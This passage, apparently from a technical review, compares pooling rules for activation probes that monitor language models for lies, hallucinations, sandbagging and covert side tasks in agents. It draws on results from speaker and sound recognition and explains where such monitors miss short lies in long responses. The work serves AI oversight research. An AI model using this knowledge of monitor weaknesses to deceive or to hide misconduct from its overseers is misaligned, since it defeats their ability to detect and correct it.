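The evidence is less clear on whether the standard deviation should replace the mean or be used with it. Wang and colleagues trained most of their networks only on the original recordings. When they added noisy copies to the training data and tested on Cantonese and Tagalog telephone speech, the two ResNet versions were almost tied. Stafylakis, Rohdin and Burget (2021), in *Speaker embeddings by modeling channel-wise correlations*, also trained with noisy copies, and in their VoxCeleb tests the standard deviation alone did worse than the mean and standard deviation together.

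Silnova, Stafylakis and colleagues (2022) ran a harder test in *Analyzing speaker verification embedding extractors and back-ends under language and channel mismatch*. Their training recordings were mostly in English, their test recordings were mostly in other languages, and the recording channels differed too. The standard deviation alone had the lowest equal error rate, 8.38% compared with 8.74% for the mean and standard deviation together, though their detection costs were nearly the same (0.473 and 0.474).

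| Test with a ResNet | Mean | Mean and standard deviation | Standard deviation | Covariance or correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb, no noisy copies (Wang and colleagues) | 2.35 | 1.94 | 1.56 | 1.95 |
| VoxCeleb, noisy copies (Stafylakis and colleagues) | not tested | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.16 |
| New languages and channels (Silnova and colleagues) | not tested | 8.74 | 8.38 | 9.44 |

One possible reason for the result under mismatch is that constant offsets do not affect the standard deviation. If a telephone line adds a constant c to a feature in every frame, the mean rises by c and the standard deviation stays the same. The same would hold for a language model if the subject of a text shifted the activations at every token by the same amount. In practice, a change of language or subject also alters the spread, so the standard deviation is only partly protected.

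The last column of the table concerns statistics that relate pairs of features. Covariance pooling measures how each pair varies together over the recording. Correlation pooling first rescales every feature to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and then averages the products:

C_ab = (1/n) Σ zᵢₐzᵢ_b,

where zᵢₐ is the rescaled value of feature a in frame i. The rescaling removes both the mean and the standard deviation, so only the relations between features remain.

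Stafylakis and colleagues took the idea of correlation pooling from image style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. Style transfer uses correlations between features to represent an image's style separately from what it depicts. They treat a voice as the style of a recording and its words as the content. Their best version reduced the error rate from 1.40% to 1.16%, but the seven other versions had error rates between 1.41% and 1.74% on the same test. Correlation pooling was clearly the worst of the three rules in the comparison by Silnova and colleagues.

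### Frozen speech models

Training an x-vector network changes the layers below the pooling step, so the frame features adapt to whatever statistic follows, whereas a language-model probe has to use activations as they are. An x-vector network can even measure spread with an ordinary mean, if one of its features learns to approximate the square of another. In speech, the closest comparison to a probe is a small classifier on top of a large, frozen pretrained model.

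*Extracting Speaker and Emotion Information from Self-Supervised Speech Models via Channel-Wise Correlations* (Stafylakis, Mošner and colleagues, 2022) tested this with HuBERT and WavLM, two models that learn from unlabelled speech. In identifying which of 1,251 speakers made a recording, accuracy with HuBERT was 89.3% for the mean alone, 90.6% with the standard deviation added and 95.5% for correlations. With WavLM, it was 93.0%, 94.9% and 97.7%. In recognising emotions, adding the standard deviation to the mean raised accuracy from 60.5% to 68.6% with HuBERT and from 66.7% to 69.9% with WavLM, and correlations gave similar results.

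The correlation classifier for speakers was also much larger. Each frame was reduced to 256 numbers before pooling, so the classifier received 256 inputs from the mean, 512 from the mean and standard deviation together, or 32,640 from the correlations. Some of the correlthe correlation classifier's advantage may come from this extra capacity. The training set had well over 100,000 recordings, far more than most collections of labelled lies.

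Other studies of pretrained speech models found less benefit. *Unsupervised Speech Representation Pooling Using Vector Quantization* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared pooling rules on four tasks with three versions of wav2vec 2.0. Adding the standard deviation raised average accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points when recordings were classified by their nearest neighbour in the training data, but changed it by less than 1 point in either direction with a trained classifier.

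The effect also depended on the task. With the two larger models, adding the standard deviation raised the trained classifier's accuracy at recognising what a speaker wanted (from 91.3% to 94.1% for one model) but lowered its accuracy at identifying the speaker (from 67.9% to 60.9% for the same model). The results for the smallest model are less reliable, because three of the four accuracies listed for statistics pooling are identical to those for an attention method, which suggests a copying error.

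*Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (Kakouros, Kocharov and Räsänen, 2026) used frozen models to classify whether an adult was talking to a child or to another adult. With WavLM-large on clean laboratory recordings, accuracy was 90.8% for mean pooling, 91.7% when the standard deviation was added and 89.2% for covariance pooling. These differences are small compared with the 4 to 6 point variation between test splits. On noisy everyday recordings from a location absent from training, all three pooling methods scored about 64%.

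The size of the classifier depended on the pooling method. For a model with 768 numbers per frame, Kakouros and colleagues count 768 inputs for the mean alone, 1,536 for the mean and standard deviation, and 294,528 for covariances. The first layer of their classifier would need about 0.4 million, 0.8 million and 151 million weights respectively.

In one case, adding the standard deviation to the mean made speaker verification worse. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Speaker Recognition Using Isomorphic Graph Attention Network Based Pooling on Self-Supervised Representation*, trained wav2vec 2.0 further on speaker data before pooling its last layer. The equal error rate was 1.75% with the mean alone and 1.90% with the standard deviation added. A single frame worked as well as the mean, with error rates between 1.72% and 1.76% for the first, middle, last and a randomly chosen frame. After this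 training, nearly every frame identified the speaker, so differences between frames provided little extra information.

### The same mean with a different spread

The case for trying statistics pooling on a language model is easiest to see with token scores. Suppose two responses have 100 tokens each. Every token in the first scores 0.3. In the second, ten tokens score 3 and ninety score 0. Both means are 0.3, so mean pooling can't distinguish the responses. The standard deviation is 0 in the first and

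√[(10 × 3²)/100 − 0.3²] = √0.81 = 0.9

in the second. If the ten high scores are a lie and the flat response is harmless, the spread separates them perfectly.

Real token scores are noisy, so even a harmless response has some spread. In the first section's worked example, harmless scores had a standard deviation of 1 and a lie raised ten tokens by 3. In a response of n tokens, the lie increases the variance (the square of the standard deviation) by about 10 × 3²/n = 90/n. The estimated variance has random noise of about √(2/n), so the ratio of shift to noise is 90/√(2n), or about 64/√n, compared with 30/√n for the mean.

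The standard deviation is about twice as sensitive as the mean to this lie, but the lie's effect on both shrinks at the same rate as the response gets longer. At 1% false positives, the standard deviation would catch about 98% of lies in responses of 100 tokens, 35% at 1,000 tokens and 5% at 10,000. That is more than the mean would catch at every length, but far fewer than the maximum would catch at 1,000 tokens and above, so statistics pooling doesn't solve the problem of detecting a short lie in a long response.

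The spread's advantage over the mean also depends on how strongly the lie affects each token. If the lie raises scores by *a* times the standard deviation of the noise, the spread is *a*/√2 times as sensitive as the mean, so the mean is the better statistic when *a* is below about 1.4. If deception raises every token's score by the same amount, the standard deviation doesn't change, which is a reason to keep the mean as well.

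The speaker results are a limited guide to detecting lies because a person's identity is present in nearly every frame, while a lie may occupy one sentence. Ge and colleagues could pick a frame at random and lose almost nothing, but a random token from a 1,000-token report with a ten-token lie would fall outside the lie 99% of the time. Activations after the lie may still reflect it, but this has to be measured. Statistics pooling seems more promising for conduct that affects a whole response, such as playing a less capable character throughout a test, because a sustained way of writing is present throughout the text, much as a voice is throughout a recording.

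### What else the spread encodes

Many harmless features of a response also change the spread of its activations. A reply that combines prose, code and a table will probably have more varied activations than one in plain prose, regardless of honesty. If most lies in the training data are conversational and most honest examples are technical, a probe can use the spread to recognise the genre. The analogy with image style adds to this concern, because statistics that capture style help with speaker recognition, but style is mostly a distraction for a deception probe.

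Response length also affects the measured spread. In the extreme case from the first section, each block of ten neighbouring tokens shares the same noise. A harmless 20-token response then has only two independent values, and its expected variance is half the true variance because it is measured around the average of those same two values. A 1,000-token response has 100 independent values, and its expected variance is 99% of the true variance. Short responses would therefore look more uniform than long ones for reasons unrelated to honesty.

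Statistics pooling also doubles the number of weights in a linear probe. For activations with 4,096 numbers, the probe needs 4,096 weights for the mean alone and 8,192 with the standard deviation. Deception datasets often have only hundreds or a few thousand examples, so the extra weights make it easier for the probe to fit accidental features of the training set. A smaller version scores each token first, then takes the mean and standard deviation of the scores. This adds only one number per response, but it detects only variation along the direction the probe already uses.

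Pooling before scoring measures something different from scoring before pooling. Suppose the token vectors in one response alternate between (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those in another alternate between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In both responses, each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so statistics pooling gives identical vectors. But with w = (1, 1), the token scores alternate between 2 and −2 in the first response and are all 0 in the second. The responses differ in the covariance of the two coordinates, which is 1 in the first and −1 in the second.

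### Covariance probes on language models

No published study seems to have tested plain statistics pooling on language-model activations to detect deception, sandbagging or other misconduct. Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) tested probes for unsafe responses on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using those three methods and the highest average over 16-token windows.

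Covariance pooling has reached language models, however, in a form that avoids the huge number of inputs. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* presented it in connection with genomic models, which process DNA sequences. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* applies it to a language model's reasoning, to estimate whether a forecast is correct. Let X be a matrix with one row of D numbers for each of n tokens. The pooled result is

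(1/n)(XL)ᵀ(XR),

where L and R are learned matrices with k columns each. Each column defines a direction, and thus a token score. Each of the k² numbers in the result is the average product of one score from L and one from R, so it is large when both scores are high on the same tokens. With D = 4,096 and k = 16, this takes about 131,000 weights, compared with about 8.4 million for a linear probe on all the covariances.

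The formula does not subtract the mean first, so it mixes level and spread. If L and R both contain the probe's direction w, one of the k² numbers is the average squared score, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Of the two responses with a mean of 0.3, the one with flat scores gets 0.09 and the one where ten tokens stand out gets 0.9. This separates them, but a response that scores 0.95 on every token would also reach 0.9.

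Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the main test on misconduct. One of their four probes, early-fusion covariance (EFC), joins the activations from six layers at each token and projects them to a small vector. It then applies a linear classifier to the mean of these vectors and to learned features of their covariance. On Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false positive rate, EFC flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after an agent started its secret task than a separate language model that read the transcript. In SHADE-Arena, EFC also caught more of these steps than the other three probes on two of the three largest models.

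It is unclear how much the covariance contributed, because none of the four probes uses the mean over tokens without the covariance. The two simpler probes read a single token, so EFC differs from them in how many tokens it reads as well as in the statistics it uses. The fourth probe, a small transformer with no explicit covariance features, did as well as EFC on Kimi K3, where both beat the single-token probes. Their advantage on that model may therefore come from reading several tokens and letting the layers interact.

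The scored span in these tests was also short, because EFC read only the appended question and its prewritten answer. Their wording was the same for every step in a given test, so the probe could not use the length or genre of the agent's text. The results therefore support covariance pooling over a fixed question and answer, but they provide little evidence about pooling a whole response of varying length.

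*Rift* (2026) studies a related quantity, the rank of a model's hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions they occupy. In three models trained to follow instructions, rank was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high when the model lied when told to as when it answered the same question honestly, and it was higher for all 92 facts tested. This is encouraging for measures of spread, but each comparison requires an honest answer to the same question, which a monitor usually lacks. Without such pairs, the measure did not reliably distinguish deception from uncertainty on the smallest model.

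Researchers could test statistics pooling directly with little new work. They could take an existing linear probe, record the mean and standard deviation of its token scores for each response, and fit a second classifier to those two numbers. To rule out length and genre as explanations, they would need to compare honest and deceptive responses of the same length and genre, then repeat the test on a genre absent from training.

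## Maximum, soft-maximum and top-k pooling

Statistics pooling gives every token the same weight, so the effect of a short lie still fades as the response grows. Other rules give most or all of the weight to the tokens with the highest scores. Besides max pooling, these include top-k pooling, which averages the k highest scores, and the soft maximum, a weighted average whose weights rise with the scores themselves, for example

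s = Σ sᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢ/τ).

Soft-maximum pooling gives a result close to the maximum when the temperature τ is small and close to the mean when τ is large. McKenzie and colleagues included a rule of this kind, the "Softmax Probe", in their comparison and believed that nobody had used it on activations before.

The pooling rule affects training as well as the final score. When only the whole response has a label, the rule determines how much each token contributes to each probe update, and in which direction. Researchers have analysed this most closely in sound event detection.

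### Which frames learn from a recording's label

A sound event detector finds sounds such as car horns or sirens in a recording. Marking when each sound starts and stops is slow, so most training recordings only have a list of the sounds they contain. Wang, Li and Metze (2018) asked in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* which pooling rule lets a network learn the timing from such lists.

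For one type of sound, let yᵢ be the network's probability that the sound is present in frame i, and y the pooled probability for the recording. Training lowers the logistic loss L, computed from y and the recording's label. Its gradient for one frame is the product of two factors:

∂L/∂yᵢ = (∂L/∂y)(∂y/∂yᵢ).

The sign of ∂L/∂y depends only on the label, and the pooling rule determines ∂y/∂yᵢ. In a positive recording, training therefore raises the probability of every frame for which ∂y/∂yᵢ is positive and lowers it for every frame for which ∂y/∂yᵢ is negative. In a negative recording, it does the opposite. The last column of the table gives ∂y/∂yᵢ for a recording with four frames whose probabilities are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

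| Rule | Pooled probability y | ∂y/∂yᵢ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max yᵢ | 1 for the highest frame, 0 for the rest | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Average | (1/n) Σ yᵢ | 1/n | 0.25 for each |
| Linear softmax | Σ yᵢ² / Σ yᵢ | (2yᵢ − y) / Σ yⱼ | 0.63, 0.26, −0.12, −0.24 |
| Exponential softmax | Σ yᵢ exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yᵢ) | (1 − y + yᵢ) exp(yᵢ) / Σ exp(yⱼ) | 0.47, 0.27, 0.14, 0.11 |
| Attention | Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ | wᵢ / Σ wⱼ | depends on the learned weights wᵢ |

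Max pooling gives a training signal to only one frame per recording. The signal has the right sign, but if a horn sounds three times, two of the blasts get no direct signal and the network may never learn to mark them.

Average pooling has the opposite problem because it pushes every frame's score equally. This is correct in a negative recording, where every score should fall, but in a positive recording it also raises the scores of frames without the sound. If a horn fills one second of a ten-second recording, average pooling pushes 90% of the scores the wrong way.

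Linear softmax weights each frame by its own probability. The derivative of y with respect to a frame's probability is positive only for frames above y/2, which is 0.29 in the example. In a positive recording, the frames at 0.8 and 0.5 therefore rise while those at 0.2 and 0.1 fall, so training pushes the frames towards 1 or 0. In a negative recording, all frames move towards y/2. Since y is a weighted average of the frames, this lowers y, and eventually all the frames approach zero.

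Training with exponential softmax raises the predicted probability of every frame in a positive recording, as training with average pooling does, but it raises low-probability frames less. Wang and colleagues apply the exponential to probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most e ≈ 2.7 times the smallest. This limits how far the result can differ from the average. If a probe instead applies the same formula to raw scores, before converting them to probabilities, the weights have no such limit and the result can come much closer to the maximum.

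Attention has a second set of quantities to learn, the weights, and their gradient is

∂y/∂wᵢ = (yᵢ − y) / Σ wⱼ.

In a positive recording, this shifts weight towards frames with high probabilities, as intended, but in a negative recording it shifts weight towards frames with low ones. The network can then lower the pooled probability without lowering the frame probabilities that are falsely high. Suppose a negative recording has two frames with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01 and weights 0.02 and 0.98. The pooled probability is 0.03, which is nearly correct, so the loss is small. The false frame also receives only 2% of the downward gradient, compared with 50% under average pooling, so its probability can stay high.

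The same derivatives apply to a probe on a language model, with one difference in how they act. A linear probe has a single weight vector w for all tokens, and the gradient for w is

Σ (∂L/∂yᵢ) yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the activation of token i. Max pooling moves w towards one activation in each positive response and away from one in each negative response. Other tokens with similar activations then change their scores too, even though they contributed nothing to the update. With the average, every token contributes. Features that are equally common in both classes largely cancel over the training set, so an average does less damage to a linear probe than the example of the horn might suggest.

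### Recognising an event and locating it

Wang and colleagues tested the five rules on 17 vehicle and warning sounds. They trained on 50,030 ten-second YouTube recordings labeled only at the recording level, and tested on 488 recordings with exact timings. Tagging means deciding which sounds a recording contains, and localization means deciding which one-second segments contain them. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true events found. The error rate is the number of missed, false and mislabeled events divided by the number of true events, so it can exceed 100%.

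| Rule | Tagging F1 | Localization F1 | Localization error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 45.3% | 35.4% | 84.7% |
| Average | 50.0% | 41.3% | 105.9% |
| Linear softmax | 49.5% | 43.7% | 84.3% |
| Exponential softmax | 48.5% | 42.8% | 100.6% |
| Attention | 49.2% | 40.1% | 102.5% |

The localization errors match the gradients. Max pooling found only 28% of the true segments. Average pooling found 49%, but made 3,758 false detections alongside 2,114 correct ones. Attention pooling also classified recordings correctly while misclassifying parts of them. In one recording with speech and bicycle noise but no bus, all five networks correctly predicted no bus. The attention network still gave high bus probabilities between the fourth and sixth seconds, but it placed most of its weight on other frames, where the probabilities were low.

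The average had the highest tagging score but the worst localization error rate. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2 million training recordings and 527 types of sound, the five rules were nearly equal at ranking whole recordings, with AUROCs between 0.961 and 0.966. Their localization error rates on the original test still ranged from 78.9% for linear softmax to 101.8% for the average. The average now had the highest localization F1, 46.8% against 45.4% for linear softmax, so whether linear softmax is the better choice depends on how much false detections matter.

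The small tagging differences should not carry much weight either. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), an earlier study by the same three researchers, reported a tagging F1 of 50.1% for max pooling on the same 488 recordings with a different network. That is almost five points above max pooling's result in the table and slightly above the results of the other four pooling functions.

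The localization results matter for monitoring model responses even if nobody needs to know where a lie is. If a developer trains a probe with mean pooling but then raises an alarm on the highest token score to catch short lies, honest responses can trigger false alarms. Training with mean pooling pushes down the average score of an honest response, but individual tokens can still score high.

### Why a probabilistic "or" fails

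There is a rule that seems to follow directly from the standard assumption of multiple instance learning. If yᵢ is the probability that token i is positive and the tokens are independent, the probability that at least one is positive is

y = 1 − Π (1 − yᵢ).

This is the noisy-or, which, unlike the maximum, sends a training signal to every token. Wang and colleagues tested it on speech, using labels that gave only which of 39 speech sounds occurred in each utterance. With max pooling, the network learned to locate the sounds, and its phone error rate was 40.7%, compared with 14.9% for a standard system also trained on their order. With the noisy-or, the error rate was 91.5% and the output was mostly blank.

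With noisy-or pooling, many small probabilities can combine to near certainty. In one utterance, the probability of a certain vowel stayed around 0.02 in all 130 frames, which gives a pooled value of 1 − 0.98¹³⁰ ≈ 0.93. The loss was already small, so training did little to raise the probability in any frame. Noisy-or also penalizes false alarms too heavily, because it counts each frame as separate evidence even though neighbouring frames tend to be wrong together. Both problems should be worse for language models. With 1,000 tokens, a probability of 0.003 per token gives a pooled value of 0.95.

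### Selecting tokens in a model's answer

The nearest well-measured case on language models is hallucination detection, where the aim is to find factual errors in a model's answer. As with lies, a few words can make an answer wrong. Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, built a detector called HaMI around top-k pooling. A small network scores each token, and HaMI averages the k highest scores, with

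k = ⌊0.1n⌋ + 1

for an answer of n tokens. If m⁺ is this average for a hallucinated answer and m⁻ for a correct one, the main part of the loss is 1 − m⁺ + m⁻. Training thus raises the highest-scoring tokens of wrong answers and lowers the highest-scoring tokens of correct ones. A further term penalises the squared difference between neighbouring scores, so that the signal can spread to the words around an error.

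Niu and colleagues compared selecting tokens with reading a fixed position, using two models and two question sets. HaMI's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the first token's and 0.007 to 0.030 higher than the last token's. The answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so k was 2. Each test set contained about 400 answers, too few to establish a gap as small as 0.007. HaMI also scales the activations by how consistently the model answers when asked the same question several times. In three of the four combinations of model and question set, this scaling helped more than switching from the last token to selected tokens.

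Because k is a fixed share of the answer's length, HaMI averages more scores in longer answers. For a 740-token answer, it averages the 75 highest scores, and one wrong year would supply only two or three of them. In the first section's worked example, where the lie is ten tokens long and the false positive rate is 1%, averaging the top tenth of scores would catch over 99% of lies in 100-token responses. It would catch about 65% at 1,000 tokens, close to the maximum's 67%. At 10,000 tokens it would catch only about 8%, compared with 34% for the maximum, because most of the thousand scores it averages would come from harmless tokens that happen to score high.

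Linear softmax has a similar weakness. If the ten tokens of a lie each have a probability of 1 and all other tokens have exactly 0, the pooled score is 1 regardless of response length. If the other tokens have a probability of 0.01 instead, the score is 0.51 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.10 for one of 10,000.

### Training on the highest token of a span

A more expensive approach is to label the parts of an answer that could be wrong. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a language model with web search to check the names, dates, quantities and citations in long answers. Even these labels are too coarse to apply to every token. In the span "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong, and a loss that treats every token of the span as false would train the probe to treat "born in" as a sign of error.

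The loss therefore combines a term for tokens with a term for the highest score in each span:

(1 − ω) Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ ℓ(yₛ, max pᵢ).

Here ℓ is the logistic loss, pᵢ is the probe's probability for token i, yᵢ and yₛ are the token and span labels, and cᵢ gives tokens inside a span ten times the weight of others. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1. At first nearly every token provides a signal, so training doesn't depend on the untrained probe's highest-scoring token, which is arbitrary. Later the maximum term dominates, and a false span needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a true span must score low.

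Linear probes that scored each entity by its highest-scoring token reached AUROCs of 0.854 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.867 on Llama-3.3-70B. The best measures based on the models' uncertainty reached 0.760 and 0.714. At a 10% false-positive rate, the probes found 59% and 65% of the hallucinated entities. The accuracy of the labels limits these figures. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in text, their labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the correct entities.

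The median span was five tokens long, so the maximum here covers far fewer tokens than it would in a whole response, which limits how high a harmless peak can rise by chance. In one test, however, Obeso and colleagues took the maximum over complete responses. These were solutions to mathematics problems, which have no entities to check, and the probes had not been trained on mathematics. The probes distinguished wrong solutions from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.845 on the smaller model and 0.864 on the larger. The main results do not include other pooling rules, so it is unclear how much the maximum contributed to this success.

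Obeso and colleagues found that probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below probes trained on short answers. The loss was about 0.10 when probes trained on short answers were tested on long ones, and adding more short training examples did not close that gap.

### The maximum of each learned feature

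HaMI and the span-max probes score each token before pooling, whereas the network of Fujikawa and Sato pools first and can thus combine evidence from different tokens. It computes 256 learned features uᵢ from each activation hᵢ, their maxima vⱼ over the answer, and a score z:

uᵢ = max(0, Wᵀhᵢ), vⱼ = maxᵢ uᵢⱼ, z = w·v.

Their argument for the maximum concerns the size of the training signal. Define an answer's margin as z for a hallucinated answer and −z for a correct one, so a positive margin means a correct classification. A small training step on that answer alone increases its margin in proportion to the squared length of the gradient of z. Now suppose that feature j is above zero on a fraction αⱼ of the tokens. Under the maximum, its gradient comes from the single token with the highest value. Under the mean, the active tokens contribute but the sum is divided by the length of the answer,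 so the gradient is at most about αⱼ times as long. Squaring gives αⱼ². If a feature is active on 10 of 740 tokens, the squared gradient under the maximum is thus about 5,500 times as large. (The exact bound includes a correction for active tokens whose activations are longer than that of the highest-scoring token, but this was small in practice.)

The features Fujikawa and Sato measured were much less sparse. In long answers, the typical feature was active on about half of the tokens, and the squared gradient was 16 to 18 times as large under the maximum as under the mean. The theorem also applies equally to correct and hallucinated answers, so it describes how strongly an answer changes the network, not whether the change helps on new answers. They also trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients, which should remove much of any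 overall difference in gradient size.

They tested the network on LongFact++, a set of prompts from Obeso and colleagues that ask for detailed factual answers. The answers had a median length of about 740 tokens. The table gives the AUROC for whole answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe at a fixed position | 0.647 | 0.637 |
| HaMI, without repeated sampling | 0.711 | 0.665 |
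| Mean of learned features | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of learned features | 0.783 | 0.739 |
| Soft maximum of token scores | 0.784 | 0.752 |

Every rule that pools over the answer clearly beats the probes that read one position. Answer length alone gives at most 0.586, so it does not explain the results. The maximum beats the mean on the smaller model (95% interval for the difference: 0.014 to 0.034) and ties with it on the larger one. Yet the gradient ratio was slightly higher on the larger model (17.8 compared with 15.9). If gradient size were the main reason for the maximum's advantage, the maximum should have beaten the mean on the larger model too.

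The soft maximum in the table is log-sum-exp pooling, whose usual form is (1/r) log[(1/n) Σ exp(r sᵢ)]. It approaches the mean when r is small and the maximum when r is large. The value of r is learned during training. This method did best on both models, although it scored below the feature-wise maximum in 11 of 12 tests on short answers.

On those short answers, from four question sets and three models, the feature-wise maximum beat the mean in all 12 combinations, by an average of 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC depending on the model. At a 10% false-positive rate, it detected an average of 68% of hallucinations, compared with 64% for the mean. The result depends on learning the features before pooling. When Fujikawa and Sato took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations and then applied the network, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the 12 combinations. A raw coordinate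 usually has no meaning of its own, so its highest value carries little information, and combining peaks from different tokens destroys relations between coordinates that the network could have used.

The number of features also matters. With a single feature, the method is almost the same as taking the highest token score, and its AUROC on one question set was 0.833, compared with 0.770 for the mean. With 256 features, the AUROCs were 0.924 and 0.896. Adding features therefore improved both rules by more than switching from the mean to the maximum did. In the same study, the mean of learned features beat HaMI without repeated sampling in 11 of 12 tests on short answers and in both tests on long ones, which supports this finding. However, HaMI also uses a different loss, so pooling may not be the only cause.

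The maximum still outperformed the mean in all 12 cases when Fujikawa and Sato trained on three of the question sets and tested on the fourth, which covered a different subject, such as biomedicine. AUROC fell by an average of 0.036 for the maximum and 0.040 for the mean. The largest drop for the maximum was 0.120, from 0.899 to 0.779. All four sets require one-sentence answers, so this test does not cover changes in length or format.

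### When the results should carry over to deception

A lie such as an invented test result in an otherwise accurate report fits the standard assumption most closely. The case for maximum or soft-maximum pooling is strongest for lies of this kind, especially if training starts with a signal from many tokens, as in the schedule of Obeso and colleagues.

Even this match is looser than it seems, because the LongFact++ results do not test for one error in a long answer. Fujikawa and Sato count an answer as hallucinated only if at least 10% of its checked entities are unsupported. The typical answer had 13 or 14 checked entities, so it needed at least two errors, and 67% of the smaller model's test answers were labelled hallucinated. Because the label depends on the share of unsupported entities, it should favour the mean. The maximum still did as well or better, which is encouraging, but its advantage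 for an isolated lie remains unmeasured.

A more basic difference is that a lie, unlike a hallucination, depends on what the model believes. Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model detected errors in other models' text almost as well as in that model's own text, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. The probed model did not write the other models' text, so much of the signal must come from reading the text with some knowledge of the facts. A deception probe that relied on the same signal would flag honest mistakes and miss statements that are true but misleading. The positions of peaks in hallucinated text are therefore weak evidence of where peaks would occur when a model knows that it is lying.

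Some deceptive responses contain no false token. Obeso and colleagues describe a related problem with errors in the relation between real entities, as when an answer wrongly blames a real senator's opposition for a treaty's failure. Their labelling procedure marks the whole phrase in such cases, because no single name or date is wrong. A response that misleads by omission is an even harder case. In the matched pairs of Bajwa and Poesio, where only the instructions differ, the evidence could be weak at many tokens instead of strong at a few, and the mean would then use it better than the maximum.

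Rules that favour high scores are also sensitive to conspicuous words. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that several probes for harmful user requests gave high scores to a few technical terms, and so mistook discussions of game strategy for real harmful intent. Its remedy is itself a form of top-k pooling over windows. A deception probe could make the same mistake with words such as "secret" or "pretend", which appear in honest summaries of spy novels as well as in lies. Max pooling makes this more likely when training data are scarce. With 500 deceptive examples, each pass through the data moves w towards only 500 activations, and if many of them belong to the same few words, the probe will learn to detect those words.

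## Attention pooling

Max pooling and its soft variants use a token's score to set its weight. A word that scores high in most contexts, such as "secret", therefore also gets a large weight in those contexts. Attention pooling learns one direction in the activations for a token's weight and another for its score, so it can give little weight to the highest-scoring token, which a soft maximum cannot do.

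### Separate directions for weight and score

For token activations x₁ to xₙ, an attention probe with one head computes

aᵢ = exp(q·xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·xⱼ) and s = Σ aᵢ (v·xᵢ) + b.

The vector q is the query, and v is the value direction. Training adjusts q, v and b together to lower the logistic loss on whole responses. Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this probe for language models in 2025. It is simpler than Okabe and colleagues' version for speaker recognition, which computes the weights with a small network.

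Suppose four tokens have the attention scores and token scores below, and b = 0.

| Token | Attention score q·xᵢ | exp(q·xᵢ) | Weight aᵢ | Token score v·xᵢ | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.81 | 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | −1 | −0.04 |
| Sum | | 24.80 | 1.00 | | 1.85 |

The pooled score is 1.85. For the same token scores, the mean is 1.5, the last token's score is −1 and the maximum is 4. A soft maximum with a temperature of 1 gives 3.62 because it must weight the first token most heavily.

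Attention pooling reduces to mean pooling if q = 0, because all weights are then equal, and to the soft maximum with temperature τ if q = v/τ. An attention probe can therefore fit its training data at least as well as a mean or soft-maximum probe, provided that training finds the right q.

When q is small, the score is approximately

s ≈ v·μ + qᵀCv + b,

where μ is the mean of the token activations and C is their covariance matrix. The term qᵀCv is the covariance between the attention scores and the token scores. In the example it is 0.25, so the approximation gives 1.75, close to the exact 1.85. A mildly uneven attention probe is thus a mean probe with one covariance feature added, which connects it to the covariance pooling described earlier.

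A probe with several heads gives each head its own query and value direction and adds up the results. One head can then respond to a false claim while another responds to the request that led to it. For activations with 8,192 numbers, one head needs 16,384 weights and eight heads need 131,072. Kramár and colleagues use ten heads and first pass each activation through a small neural network that all the heads share. Hollinsworth and colleagues use a probe that attends over the model's layers as well as the tokens.

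In the basic formula, a token's position matters only through its activation. *Attention Probes* (EleutherAI, 2025) adds a position term p·i to the attention score of token i, with a learned p for each head. A large positive p reproduces last-token readout. Even a small p learned from short responses can make the probe ignore most of a long response. With p = 0.01 and otherwise equal attention scores, the last token gets 2.7 times the weight of the first in a 100-token response and about 22,000 times the weight in a 1,000-token response.

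### Updating the score token by token

A language model's own attention layers compare every token with all the tokens before it, so their cost grows with the square of the text's length. An attention probe avoids this because its query is the same for every token. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs only two running numbers: the sum of the exponentials so far, Zₙ, and the pooled score so far, Aₙ. When a new token arrives with attention score e and token score t, the update is

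Zₙ₊₁ = Zₙ + exp(e), β = exp(e)/Zₙ₊₁, Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + β(t − Aₙ).

Here β is the new token's weight. After the first three tokens of the example, Z = 23.80 and A = 1.97. The fourth token has e = 0 and t = −1, so β = 1/24.80 = 0.04 and the score falls to 1.97 − 0.04 × 2.97 = 1.85, as in the table.

Large attention scores would make Z overflow. In 32-bit arithmetic, this already happens at a score of 100. Kramár and colleagues therefore store ℓ = log Z and compute

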